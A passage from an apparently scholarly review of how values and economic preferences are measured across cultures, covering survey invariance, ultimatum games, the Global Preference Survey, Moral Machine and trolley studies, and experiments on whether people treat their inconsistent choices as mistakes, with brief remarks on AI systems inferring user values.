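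In their rejoinder, *Against the Mainstream*, Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert repeat that the arithmetic makes the standard tests inconclusive. They also argue that random errors cancel out when researchers average thousands of answers. That is true, but averaging more answers would not remove the one-point bias in the example.

The disagreement has since spread to other questionnaires. *The mismeasure of culture*, by Kusano and colleagues (2025), argues that invariance testing arose from concern about fairness when schools and employers select individuals. An employer should ignore a cultural influence on test scores, but a researcher who compares cultures wants to measure it. An earlier team had ruled out comparing country averages from a 30-country study of how fair people think their society is, because the intercepts differed. Kusano and colleagues reanalysed the study and defend the comparison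 by pointing to correlations with outside measures. A commentary, *The mismeasure of comparability*, agrees that failing an invariance test should not automatically rule out a comparison, but doubts that correlations with outside indices can replace the test.

Neither side has shown that the whole emancipative ranking is right or wrong. For the choice questions, the dispute makes fairly little practical difference. Sokolov compared countries' raw averages with averages that allowed for differences in loadings and intercepts. The two sets of averages correlated at 0.91 to 0.94 in three survey waves and at 0.82 in another. A large gap between two countries is therefore probably real, but the order of countries with similar scores depends on the method.

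### Remedies and their record

Anchoring vignettes are short descriptions of fictional people, whom respondents rate on the same scale as themselves. Suppose Pia and Ravi both rate their own say in government at 3 out of 5. If Pia rates a fictional character at 2 and Ravi rates the same character at 4, Pia thinks she has more say than the character and Ravi thinks he has less. Gary King and colleagues used this method in China and Mexico in 2004. Chinese respondents rated their own say in government higher than Mexican respondents did, but the order reversed when the researchers used the characters as a common standard, as one would expect from the two political systems.

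The method assumes that people judge the characters by the standard they use for themselves, and that everyone understands the descriptions the same way. It also lengthens the survey. René Mõttus and colleagues (2012) asked people in 21 countries to rate their own conscientiousness and that of 30 characters. People rated the characters similarly everywhere, and adjusting for the small differences hardly changed the country ranking. Local standards therefore don't seem to explain countries' scores on this trait, even if they affect answers about independence.

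Approximate invariance is easier to apply because it needs no extra questions. In one version, researchers assume that differences between countries' loadings and intercepts centre on zero, and choose how far they may vary. A variance of 0.01 puts 95% of the differences within about 0.2 of zero, and a variance of 0.05 within about 0.44. Simulations suggest that even the larger variance causes little bias in averages. This depends on the differences partly cancelling out, which they won't if a response style pushes every answer the same way. More questionnaires will also pass a more lenient test, so all 19 Schwartz values passed partly because the standard was lower.

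Ranking questions stop people from giving everything a high score, but they don't ensure that the items mean the same thing everywhere. The World Values Survey has people rank four national goals, including fighting rising prices and protecting free speech. Ippel, Gelissen and Moors (2014) analysed these rankings with a method suited to ranking data and still found no measurement invariance across ten Western European countries.

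Researchers can also compare how people in each country rank values, instead of comparing their scores. In *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, Schwartz and Bardi (2001) found much the same order nearly everywhere, with benevolence, self-direction and universalism at the top and power, tradition and stimulation at the bottom. They therefore recommend comparing each country's order with this common one. We learn little about Singapore from finding that Singaporeans rate benevolence above power, because most other people do too. A bias that raises every answer equally can't affect the order, but a shared wish to look kind could contribute to it.

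Researchers can also match the people they compare instead of adjusting the answers. Geert Hofstede compared employees of the computer company IBM in 40 countries. He reasoned that they had similar education and training, so any remaining differences must be cultural (Van Vlimmeren, Moors and Gelissen, 2017, *Clusters of cultures*). Heine and colleagues suggest that the employees may also have had a common standard, IBM's style of management. But matching doesn't fix faulty translations, and IBM's staff were not typical of their countries.

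### How steady country rankings are

Country averages are steadier than individual answers because random errors largely cancel out. Suppose 10% of the variation in answers is between countries and 90% is between people within them. With 1,500 people surveyed per country, chance adds only 0.9 / 1,500 = 0.0006 to the between-country variance of 0.1. The averages would then have a reliability of 0.1 / 0.1006, or over 99%, even if many people would answer differently the next day. But a steady ranking can still be wrong, as in the example of obeying rules, where country B's extra half point would appear in every wave.

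When country rankings reflect real differences in values, they seem to last. Beugelsdijk, Maseland and van Hoorn (2015) used World Values Survey data to compare two generations on measures modelled on Hofstede's cultural dimensions. The younger generation was more individualistic, but countries had mostly shifted by similar amounts, so their relative positions had changed little.

Bratt examined 11 rounds of the European Social Survey from 2002 to 2024, covering 546,954 people in 39 countries. The questions were about trust rather than values. In each round, countries' simple averages correlated at 0.98 or higher with scores adjusted for differences in loadings and intercepts. The set of loadings and intercepts that differed between countries changed considerably from round to round, so some of the apparent differences were probably peculiar to the sample. The simple averages also made the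 results look more precise than the adjusted scores did.

The two methods agreed less reliably about changes within a country. For trust in politics, the correlation over time was 0.90 in the United Kingdom and 0.79 in Belgium. Differences between countries are often larger than the change within one country over two years, so a small measurement problem can matter more for a trend than for a ranking of countries.

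Even an accurate ranking describes countries, not the people in them. Minkov, Vignoles and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Culturology and Cross-Cultural Psychology*, warn against confusing the study of societies with the study of individual minds. If 90% of the variation is within countries, as in the example above, an assistant that knew only where its user lived would know very little about the user's values.

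## Experiments repeated across countries

A survey rating of 4 out of 5 can mean different things in Canada and Japan. Paid experiments avoid this problem because a player who gives away half a day's wages loses the same share of their income in either country. Players may still disagree about what they are being asked to do.

### Ultimatum games in 15 small-scale societies

In early experiments, university students in different countries played the ultimatum game in much the same way. Average offers are typically 40% to 45% of the money, and responders reject an offer of 20% about half the time. In 1996 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich found a different pattern among the Machiguenga, who farm forest plots in the Peruvian Amazon. They offered 26% on average, and responders rejected only one offer.

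*"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) compares how people played the game in 15 small-scale societies, including the Machiguenga. Players played once, with an anonymous partner, and the sum divided was usually at least a day's wages.

| Society | Average offer | Offers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Lamalera, Indonesia | 57% | Not comparable, because the researcher invented the offers |
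| Aché, Paraguay | 48% | 0 of 51 |
| Orma, Kenya | 44% | 2 of 56 |
| Au, Papua New Guinea | 43% | 8 of 30 |
| Tsimane, Bolivia | 37% | 0 of 70 |
| Hadza, Tanzania | 33% | 13 of 55 |
| Machiguenga, Peru | 26% | 1 of 21 |
| Quichua, Ecuador | 25% | 0 of 14 |

The smallest possible offer was not common in any of the societies, although proposers would make it if everyone cared only about money and expected the same of others. Fear of rejection explains only part of the generosity. For the societies where they could, the researchers used the actual rejections to calculate which offer would have earned a proposer the most. The average offer was higher than that in all of these societies, and clearly higher in about half. Proposers couldn't see the rejection figures, though, so some may have offered more to be safe.

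Two features of a society predicted its average offer. One was how much people depended on cooperation outside the family, which was essential to the whale hunters of Lamalera but not to the Machiguenga. The other was market integration, which combined how often people bought and sold things with the size of settlements and the complexity of political life. The researchers ranked the societies on both and fitted this equation:

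average offer = 0.261 + 0.021 × cooperation rank + 0.012 × market rank

Lamalera's ranks were 7 and 9, so the equation predicts an offer of 0.261 + 0.147 + 0.108, or about 52%. For the Machiguenga, with ranks of 1 and 4.5, it predicts about 34%. The actual offers were 57% and 26%, so the equation gets the order right but understates the difference.

Together the two rankings account for 47% of the variation between the societies' averages, but they are rough measures. The field researchers stood in a line and swapped places until each agreed that the society they had studied was in the right position. Henrich ranked political complexity knowing the results of the games, although an outside expert who did not know them produced a very similar ranking. With so few societies, the analysis also can't show whether markets make people more generous or generous people trade more.

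The pattern did not hold among individuals. Within most of the societies, people who worked for wages offered no more than their neighbours, and age, sex, wealth and schooling did not consistently predict offers either.

### Whether everyone played the same game

The researchers had to adapt the game to local conditions. In Lamalera they used packets of cigarettes so that it would not look like gambling, and among the Aché they compared it to sharing the fat of a hunted animal. These changes probably don't explain the main differences. When Henrich used the same procedure with three groups, the average offer was 26% among the Machiguenga, 34% among the Mapuche in Chile and 48% among students in Los Angeles.

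Players may also have understood the same procedure differently, which is harder to rule out. The Orma also played a public goods game, in which people contribute to a shared fund that the experimenter increases and divides equally. They recognised it as a *harambee*, a local collection for something like a school or a road, and contributed 58% of their money on average. The Au and their neighbours the Gnau often offered more than half in the ultimatum game, and responders often refused these offers. In their villages, accepting a large gift puts the receiver in debt to the giver, who may later demand repayment in an inconvenient form.

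Rejections can therefore be evidence of different values. A student who turns down 20% probably thinks the offer is unfair, while an Au villager who turns down 60% may want to stay independent. Counting both as concern for fairness would be the mistake that tests of measurement invariance are meant to catch in surveys.

Researchers can also easily find a local custom to explain a result once they have seen it. The Aché and the Hadza both share meat, but the Aché offered 48% and the Hadza 33%. Henrich and colleagues point out that the Hadza share reluctantly and sometimes wait until dark to sneak meat into camp. That is a plausible explanation, but if the Hadza had made generous offers, researchers could have cited their meat sharing instead. A better test would be to use local customs to predict how people will behave in a new game before anyone plays it.

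### A world survey chosen by its fit with paid choices

Running paid games with large samples in many countries is expensive. In *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*, Falk, Becker and colleagues (2018) instead used paid games to choose questions for a survey. Students at the University of Bonn played games for real money and answered a long list of questions, and the researchers selected the questions that best predicted the students' behaviour in the games. They then adapted the questions for use in other countries, and the resulting Global Preference Survey had 12 questions.

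| Trait | Hypothetical choice, with its weight | Self-description, with its weight |
|---|---|---|
| Patience | Money now or more in a year, 0.71 | Willingness to wait, 0.29 |
| Risk taking | A sure sum or a lottery, 0.47 | Willingness to take risks, 0.53 |
| Altruism | How much of a €1,000 windfall to donate, 0.64 | Willingness to give to good causes, 0.37 |
| Returning kindness | Size of a thank-you present to a helpful stranger, 0.52 | Willingness to return a favour, 0.49 |
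| Punishing unkindness | None | Three questions about revenge and punishment, 0.31 to 0.37 each |
| Trust | None | Belief that people have only the best intentions, 1 |

The questions about patience and risk adjust to each answer. Suppose Tara prefers £100 today to £150 in a year. The next question offers her more than £150 for waiting, and if she then chooses to wait, the third offers a little less. Five such questions take a minute or two and sort people into 2⁵ = 32 levels of patience.

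In 2012 the polling company Gallup put the questions to about 80,000 people in 76 countries, with a representative sample in each, usually of 1,000 people. Translators translated the questions into each language and then back into the original, and the researchers adjusted the amounts of money in them to local incomes.

The ten most patient countries were all in Western Europe or the English-speaking world, and the ten most willing to take risks were all in Africa or the Middle East. Countries that scored high on altruism also tended to score high on returning kindness (a correlation of 0.71). Within countries, patient people were more likely to save, people who took risks were more likely to smoke or be self-employed, and altruistic people were more likely to donate and volunteer. These links had the same direction in almost every country, so the answers are not purely random.

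A country's position can depend on how a preference is measured. Falk and colleagues compared their country averages with those from similar questions in the World Values Survey. The correlations were 0.49 for trust, 0.20 for altruism and 0.09 for patience, though the older survey's question for patience asked whether children should learn thrift, which is not quite the same as patience.

### Checks in Nairobi and Tehran

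Questions that predict the choices of German students might not work elsewhere. Bauer, Chytilová and Miguel (2020), in *Using survey questions to measure preferences*, tested them on 123 people from Kibera, a poor neighbourhood of Nairobi. More than half were unemployed, and about 30% had never attended secondary school. In the experiments, participants played for an average of about two and a half days' earnings. They answered the survey questions a week before or after the experiments.

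The table shows how strongly each kind of answer correlated with the paid choice. A positive figure means that the two agreed.

| Trait | Hypothetical, Bonn | Hypothetical, Nairobi | Self-description, Bonn | Self-description, Nairobi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patience | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.41 | −0.06 |
| Risk taking | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.35 | −0.02 |
| Altruism | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| Returning kindness | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.06 |

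The hypothetical choices worked nearly as well in Nairobi as in Bonn, but the self-descriptions were almost useless in Nairobi. The Nairobi sample had 123 people, so each figure could be off by nearly 0.2, but that is too little to explain most of the difference in how well self-descriptions worked in the two cities. Lack of schooling doesn't seem to be the reason either, because self-descriptions worked no better among the more educated participants. Bauer and colleagues suggest that people in the two places may interpret such general questions differently or feel different pressure to give a respectable answer.

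Hypothetical choices were unreliable for some decisions. When participants could pay to reduce another person's earnings, what they had said they would do barely predicted what they did (correlations of 0.05 to 0.14), perhaps because people are less willing to admit to spite than to impatience.

Kosfeld and Sharafi (2023), in *The Preference Survey Module*, found a similar pattern among students in Tehran. Hypothetical versions of games about trust, altruism and reciprocity predicted paid choices, while self-descriptions did so only for altruism. That study also had only about 100 participants, too few to detect a weak relation reliably.

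### Almost 2,000 students in five countries

The largest check so far is Kosfeld, Sharafi and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Economic Preferences with Behavioral Experiments and Surveys Across the Globe*. The researchers repeated the Bonn study with 1,932 students in China, Colombia, Iran, Kenya and the United States, using the same games and 120 survey questions.

The table covers the questions that had worked best in Bonn. The figures are standardised regression coefficients. In the first four rows, the first figure is for the hypothetical version of the game and the second is for the self-description. The last two rows give only the hypothetical version. For example, among Chinese students who described themselves as equally willing to take risks, those who scored one standard deviation higher on the hypothetical lottery scored 0.33 standard deviations higher on the paid one.

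| Trait | Germany | China | Colombia | Iran | Kenya | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk taking | 0.28, 0.20 | 0.33, 0.03 | 0.40, 0.17 | 0.27, 0.07 | 0.46, 0.06 | 0.32, 0.08 |
| Patience | 0.49, 0.17 | 0.47, 0.06 | 0.37, 0.06 | 0.18, 0.23 | 0.19, −0.02 | 0.47, 0.13 |
| Trust | 0.63, 0.13 | 0.56, 0.08 | 0.36, 0.09 | 0.49, 0.13 | 0.34, 0.10 | 0.59, 0.08 |
| Altruism | 0.19, 0.32 | 0.25, 0.29 | 0.23, 0.14 | 0.26, 0.10 | 0.23, −0.04 | 0.26, 0.21 |
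| Returning kindness | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Punishing unkindness | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.31 |

The hypothetical version usually predicted paid choices better, although self-descriptions did better for altruism in Germany and China and for patience in Iran. The second figures understate how well self-descriptions predict, because they measure only what a self-description adds to the hypothetical answer. On their own, self-descriptions correlated with paid choices at between 0.15 and 0.28 across all six countries combined, which is modest but stronger than in Nairobi's Kibera. Chapman and colleagues, discussed by Kosfeld and colleagues, found much weaker correlations in a representative American sample, so students may be unusually good at describing themselves.

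These results raise doubts about parts of the world survey. Falk and colleagues had left out the hypothetical games about trust, returning kindness and punishment to save time and make the questions easier to use in the field. The survey's data on trust therefore come from a single self-description, which correlated at 0.14 to 0.22 with trust in paid experiments in the five new countries. Its measures of patience and risk taking are better supported because they include hypothetical choices.

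Hypothetical games can succeed even though people often overstate what they would give. Their answers can show who is more generous without showing how much anyone will give. If everyone donated exactly half of what they said they would, for example, stated and actual donations would be perfectly correlated.

The paid games are also an imperfect standard. Kosfeld and colleagues checked whether participants understood the rules and left out those who failed from their main analysis. For the games about punishment, this left 321 of 395 students in China but only 109 of 397 in Colombia. Results were similar when all participants were included, but people's choices are poor evidence of their values if they misunderstood the game. Hypothetical and paid versions may also agree partly because people who misread one tend to misread the other.

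Self-descriptions predicted what students said about their lives better than paid games did, except that both kinds of measure of patience predicted saving. Students who called themselves willing to take risks were more likely to smoke and to own investments, but their choices in the paid lottery predicted neither. A shared bias could explain some of the advantage of self-descriptions, as in the earlier research on risk, because the students reported both their own traits and their own conduct.

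### The Moral Machine's three groups of countries

Researchers have no paid version of moral dilemmas to run in every country, so they compare hypothetical answers. The largest comparison comes from the Moral Machine, the website about self-driving cars. Awad and colleagues calculated the nine weights separately for each of 130 countries with at least 100 users. They then grouped the countries by joining the most similar first and merging groups step by step, which produced three large clusters.

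| Cluster | Main members | How its preferences differed |
|---|---|---|
| Western | North America and much of Europe | Between the other two on sparing the young |
| Eastern | Many Asian and Middle Eastern countries, such as Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia | Weaker preference for the young and for people of high status |
| Southern | Latin America, France and some places with French influence | Stronger preference for the young, women and fit people, weaker preference for humans over pets |

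The clusters had a similar, moderate preference for sparing people who crossed legally and a similar, weak preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers. Users in countries with lower incomes and weaker rule of law more often spared people who crossed illegally. Users favoured people of high status more strongly in countries with less equal incomes.

These links are plausible, but the sample is a problem for both the totals and the comparisons between countries. Users were disproportionately young, male and educated, and they needed internet access and an interest in the subject. Suppose that in two countries the weight for sparing the young is 0.5 among graduates and 0.3 among everyone else. If graduates make up 80% of users in the first country and 40% in the second, the overall weights will be 0.46 and 0.38, even though people with the same education have the same weight in both countries.

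The forced choices may also have affected the differences between clusters. Users mostly rejected the preference for high status when they set the sliders, so the clusters may differ on that point in bias rather than in what people think a car should do. Researchers would need to offer an equal-treatment option in every country to test this.

### Trolley problems in more than 40 countries

Simpler dilemmas have produced more consistent results. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries by 70,000 participants* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) compared three versions of the trolley problem, in each of which sacrificing one person saves five.

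| Version | How the one person dies | Average approval across countries |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | The trolley moves to a side track and hits the person there | 81% |
| Loop | The side track leads back to the five, but the person's body stops the trolley | 72% |
| Footbridge | Someone pushes the person off a bridge to stop the trolley | 51% |

In the switch version, the death is a side effect, because the five would survive even if the side track were empty. In the loop version, their survival depends on the trolley hitting the person. The footbridge version also involves pushing the person. In every country, approval was highest for the switch version, lower for the loop version and lowest for the footbridge version.

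The level of approval varied much more, especially for the footbridge. Approval tended to be lower in countries with low relational mobility, where people find it hard to leave old relationships and form new ones. The researchers suggest that people there have more reason to avoid looking like someone who would sacrifice a friend. This is only a correlation between countries, and the participants had again chosen to visit the Moral Machine website.

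In *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) repeated an American experiment in 45 countries. They separated two factors that the footbridge version combines. The first is whether the death is a means of saving the others or a side effect. The second is personal force, meaning that someone pushes the victim with their own muscles instead of, for example, operating a switch.

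In all three groups of countries (Western, Eastern and Southern), people approved less of sacrifices that involved personal force. In the American experiment, personal force also mattered more when the death was a means than when it was a side effect. This is called an interaction. For example, if a push lowered approval by 5 points when the death was a side effect and by 25 when it was a means, the interaction would be 20 points. Bago and colleagues found an interaction in the Western group, but in the Eastern and Southern groups the evidence was inconclusive and depended on which participants they excluded.

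This doesn't show that people outside the West reason differently. If equal numbers of people answer each of the four versions, the margin of error for the interaction is twice as large as for the average effect of a push, so a sample large enough to detect the effect of a push can be too small to show whether there is an interaction. Bago and colleagues also found no strong link between a country's individualism and the judgements people made there, so the usual contrast between individualist and collectivist cultures explains little here.

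### Shared patterns and differences within countries

An effect often has the same direction across countries even when its size varies. In the Global Preference Survey, women were less willing than men to take risks in 95% of countries, and Kosfeld and colleagues found the same difference in paid lotteries. Women also described themselves as more altruistic in most countries, but among the students Kosfeld and colleagues tested, this difference appeared in self-descriptions and not in paid donations. A finding can therefore repeat across many countries because people in those countries share the same bias in how they describe themselves.

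Another of the survey's findings may have this problem. People who said they were good at maths scored higher on all six traits, and Falk and colleagues suggest that cognitive ability is related to preferences in most cultures. But the traits include both altruism and a willingness to punish, and people rated their maths on the same 11-point scale, so a habit of choosing high numbers would produce the same pattern. The relation was strongest for trust, which was measured entirely by a self-rating, and weakest for patience, which was measured mostly by hypothetical choices.

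Other patterns depend on the country. Women were less patient than men in only 68% of countries, and the difference was statistically significant in 32%. Middle-aged people were the most patient in richer countries, while patience declined with age in the rest.

Most of the variation in the survey was between people in the same country. Random error exaggerates the within-country share, because it affects individual answers far more than country averages. The table shows the share of variation between countries, first as measured and then adjusted for a reliability of 0.5, roughly what Falk and colleagues expect.

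| Trait | Measured share between countries | Share if reliability is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Patience | 13.5% | 27% |
| Altruism | 12.3% | 25% |
| Returning kindness | 12.0% | 24% |
| Risk taking | 9.0% | 18% |
| Trust | 8.2% | 16% |
| Punishing unkindness | 7.0% | 14% |

Even after the correction, about three quarters or more of the variation is within countries. The shares between countries may still be too high, since a translation or response style that shifts a whole country's answers also counts as a difference between countries. In the ultimatum games, which covered much more varied ways of life, a player's society explained only about 12% of the variation in offers.

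Of the traits measured, patience differs most between countries. Suppose one country's average patience is one standard deviation of country averages above a typical country's. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the more patient country would be more patient than a random person from the typical one about 61% of the time, or 67% after the correction, compared with 50% if the two countries had the same average.

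Differences between countries can also be the opposite of differences between people within a country. According to *The Cultural Geography of Choice*, richer people are often more willing to take risks than others in their country, but people in richer countries are often less willing on average. An assistant that used the averages of wealthy countries to predict a wealthy user's willingness to take risks could wrongly conclude that it was low.

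A country may also be too large a unit of comparison. In one part of Ecuador, the Achuar and the Quichua live side by side and often marry each other. The researchers paired them at random in the ultimatum game, so proposers from both groups faced the same chance of rejection. The Achuar offered 43% of the money on average and the Quichua 25%.

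## Deciding which answers express a person's values

Suppose an Achuar player offers 43% of the money in an ultimatum game and says afterwards that a decent person gives half. To learn what the player values, a researcher has to decide how much weight to give each answer. Repeating the game and the interview would measure both answers more precisely, but it wouldn't show which one better expresses the player's values. Philosophers and economists have proposed several rules for deciding, and some experimenters have let participants decide for themselves.

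### What a better-informed person would want

In 1977 the economist John Harsanyi distinguished the preferences people show in their behaviour from their true preferences. He defined true preferences as those people would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a good state of mind for choosing. He thought only true preferences should count in moral decisions, and he excluded antisocial ones, such as those that come from envy or sadism.

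In 1979 the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed that an individual desire is rational if it would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts, a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. Most smokers already know that smoking is dangerous, so the test mainly requires them to picture the facts more vividly. If a smoker's desire for cigarettes faded after they had repeatedly pictured both the pleasure and the disease, Brandt would call it irrational.

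The philosopher Peter Railton saw that a fully informed person may need different things from an uninformed one. Someone who knows a city perfectly doesn't need a map, but would want their uninformed self to carry one. In 1986 he therefore argued that a person's good is what their informed self would want their actual self to want. In one of his examples, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. An informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids.

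These theories explain how people can be wrong about their own good, but no researcher can give anyone all the relevant facts. Giving people some of the facts may not bring them closer to the ideal. A patient who learns about a drug's side effects but not its benefits may choose worse than before. Information may also fail to change preferences that people have fitted to their circumstances, a problem that Li takes from Amartya Sen in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (2026). For example, someone who grew up with no chance of going to university may not want to go, even after learning what it offers.

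### Choices that nothing contradicts

In 2009 the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a criterion that relies on actual choices instead of imagined ones. One option ranks above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. Mina refuses cigarettes a day in advance but buys them when the time comes, so neither smoking nor not smoking ranks above the other. If she always buys the cheaper of two identical packets, the cheaper one ranks higher.

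Bernheim and Rangel would first set aside choices when there is independent evidence that they were mistakes. They mention American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left, despite knowing that cars come from the right. Nobody would conclude that these visitors want to be run over. In Mina's case, if there were evidence that seeing a packet makes smokers overestimate how much they will enjoy the cigarettes, that would be a reason to set aside her purchase and keep her refusal.

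The criterion is cautious, but it often gives no answer where a developer most needs one. Applied strictly to the kidney choices that Boerstler and colleagues collected, it would rank one pair of patients for only the 20 of 55 people who never switched between them. It would give no ranking for someone who chose the same patient nine times out of ten. Excluding choices judged to be mistakes removes contradictions and so produces more rankings, but the results then depend heavily on who decides what counts as a mistake.

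### Whether there is a consistent chooser to find

Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden objected in 2016 that economists who correct people's choices assume that each person has an inner, perfectly rational agent whose preferences would be consistent without psychological errors. They imagined a cafeteria customer who reasons without error and knows everything relevant about food. This customer may still want cake when cake is at the front of the display and fruit when fruit is. Neither choice involves a false belief or faulty inference, so correcting errors would not remove the contradiction.

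*Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) cites Daniel Hausman's reply to the charge that economists invent an inner agent. He argues that economists can describe a person as having consistent preferences without believing that those preferences exist inside the person. The description is an account of what matters most to the person, who can accept or dispute it. This answers the charge, but it makes the account depend on what people say when they see it. The search for consistent preferences has more point if people disown their contradictions once they notice them than if they stand by both answers, as two of Lichtenstein and Slovic's students did with their bets.

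### Letting people settle their own conflicts

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, whether they wanted each of six standard rules of decision theory to choose lotteries for them. One rule, transitivity, gives A rather than C to anyone who prefers A to B and B to C. Another is independence, which Nora broke by changing her preference when both prizes became a quarter as likely.

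About 85% of participants adopted each rule. They then made 33 lottery choices. The researchers had picked many of these because people often break the rules in them. Participants broke a rule 30% of the time if they had adopted it and 24% of the time if they had not, a difference that could be due to chance.

When participants had broken a rule they had adopted, the screen showed the rule and their choices side by side. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or change nothing, and any of these decisions could determine their payment. To see whether people would adopt any rule they were offered, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each one. For example, the opposite of transitivity gives C rather than A to someone who prefers A to B and B to C. Only about 10% of participants adopted each opposite rule. The researchers later repeated the experiment online with 500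 people, using only independence and its opposite.

| Rule that people had adopted and broken | Conflicts | Changed the choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six standard rules, laboratory | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Their opposites, laboratory | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Its opposite, online | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% |

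In the laboratory, people were much more willing to change their choices to fit a sensible rule than a silly one. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that nearly half the violations were mistakes by the participants' own standards. But online, people were as likely to change their choices to fit the opposite of independence as independence itself. Some may have followed whatever rule was on the screen. Others may not have understood the rule, since people who did worse on questions about the instructions adopted the opposite rule more often.

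Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the laboratory data one rule at a time. People clearly favoured the standard rule over its opposite for only two of the six rules, transitivity and the rule that someone who picks A from A, B and C should pick A again when C is no longer available. Few people adopted some of the opposite rules, and one of these produced only seven conflicts, so the data can't settle the comparison for every rule.

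Bayle and colleagues then tested the second of these rules online with 451 Americans. Participants who had adopted and broken the rule corrected 21% of their violations on average, while those who had adopted and broken its opposite corrected 7%. The 14-point difference is a better measure of the rule's appeal than the 21%, because some people will change an answer to fit almost any rule.

### Showing the same choice in two forms

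Benjamin and colleagues gave 596 Cornell University students hypothetical choices about investing for retirement, presenting the same investments in seven ways. One screen might show two 50% chances in a row, and another the 25% chances that result from them. When a student had chosen differently on two such screens, the researchers showed both and asked whether it made sense for the choices to be the same or different, without asking the student to adopt a rule. Students could change either choice, swap both or keep both.

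The researchers also showed students pairs of choices that already agreed, to check whether people change their answers merely because someone asks. The 237 students who came back for a second session two to four weeks later changed 1.9% of these pairs, compared with 46.0% of the conflicting pairs. By the end of the second session, inconsistencies had fallen from 22.4% to 8.4% of those possible, and violations of transitivity had fallen from 38.1% to 5.3%.

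One kind of inconsistency didn't become less common, going from 13.9% at the start to 14.2% at the end. Some students chose differently late in an investment plan depending on whether they had turned down a safe investment earlier or had never had that option. That this difference persisted suggests that some people do care about what they have given up. An AI system that treated every inconsistency as an error would overlook that concern.

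People can become consistent by settling on any answer, so Benjamin and colleagues also checked whether students gave the same answers in both sessions. Students' first answers matched 68.1% of the time and their final answers 72.2%. Among students who saw the same sums of money in both sessions, first answers matched 72.5% of the time and final answers 77.7%. Reconsidering brought students somewhat closer to a stable set of preferences, but it did much more to remove contradictions within a session.

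### The prompt to revise is an instrument too

When students changed a choice to remove a conflict, Benjamin and colleagues asked them why. In 45.7% of cases, students said they had made a mistake the first time, and in 38.4% they said that answering the questions had changed what they wanted. A corrected mistake is evidence of what the student wanted all along. In the second group of cases, the procedure seems to have helped form the preference, as the choice of task may have done in the experiments with bets.

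The check with matching pairs doesn't rule out pressure to be consistent, because those students had no conflict to resolve. Benjamin and colleagues admit that their wording may have added to the pressure. The screen told students they had chosen one option in one question "but" the other option in another, and the researchers now recommend "and" instead of "but". They also criticise the Ohio experiment for showing people a simple, attractive rule without any reason to break it. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people arguments on both sides in 1974, participants found the argument against independence more convincing.

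Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, changed the Ohio procedure to meet such criticisms. They left out the silly rules, which might have made the others look good by comparison. They let participants at the University of Bonn revise all their choices, including those that already fitted the rules, and used lotteries that gave people a possible reason to break a rule. In one example, a random draw determined which column both lotteries paid from.

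| Chance of each column | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second lottery | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Two lotteries each offer a 20% chance of €30, but the first also offers a 42% chance of €9 and the second only 38%. The first is therefore better under a rule called dominance. But someone who picks it has a 20% chance of getting nothing and knowing that the other lottery would have paid €30. A person who hates that kind of regret might choose the second on purpose.

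Herweg and colleagues classified a violation as a mistake if the person ended up accepting the rule and changing their choices to fit it, and as intentional if the person ended up rejecting the rule and still breaking it. About 70% of the violations they could classify were intentional, which seems to contradict the Ohio result. But much of the disagreement comes from whom the researchers counted. Nielsen and Rehbeck let people resolve a conflict only if they had adopted the rule at the start. When Herweg and colleagues applied the same restriction to their own data, the share of intentional violations fell by about 30 percentage points for every rule.

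| Rule | Intentional, all participants | Intentional, only those who first adopted the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 45.3% | 12.8% |
| Transitivity | 73.2% | 43.4% |
| Same odds, same choice | 75.0% | 45.0% |
| Ignore a prize that both lotteries share | 90.6% | 62.5% |

Each way of counting has a bias. The Ohio method leaves out people who never liked the rule and so had no conflict to resolve. The Bonn method can make people look more defiant than they are, because someone may agree with transitivity and still prefer to choose for themselves. If that person breaks the rule by accident and then leaves their choices unchanged, the researchers count the violation as intentional. Participants left their first decision about a rule unchanged in about 90% of cases, so this could have happened often.

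The display also mattered. With layouts that showed how the prizes of the two lotteries lined up, 52% of 237 participants broke dominance at least once. None of another 112 people, who saw the same lotteries as simple lists of prizes and their chances, broke it. A developer who used the simple lists would find no conflict to ask about.

These experiments don't support a general estimate of how many contradictions are mistakes, but they do suggest precautions for an assistant that asks users to reconcile their answers. It could let users keep both answers, include some pairs that already agree, and ask again a few weeks later. All these studies concerned money and risk, so it is unknown whether people would respond to questions about loyalty or honesty as they do to questions about lotteries.

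Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that asking people about their preferences always helps to shape those preferences. They distinguish momentary wants, practical goals, long-term commitments and abstract values, which can conflict. In their view, developers should therefore control how an AI system influences what people come to want, and make sure that people would endorse the changes on reflection. But a system that can change what people want may also change what they endorse. Asking them beforehand which changes they would welcome avoids part of this problem, though they may not yet know enough to judge.

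### Standards for a role

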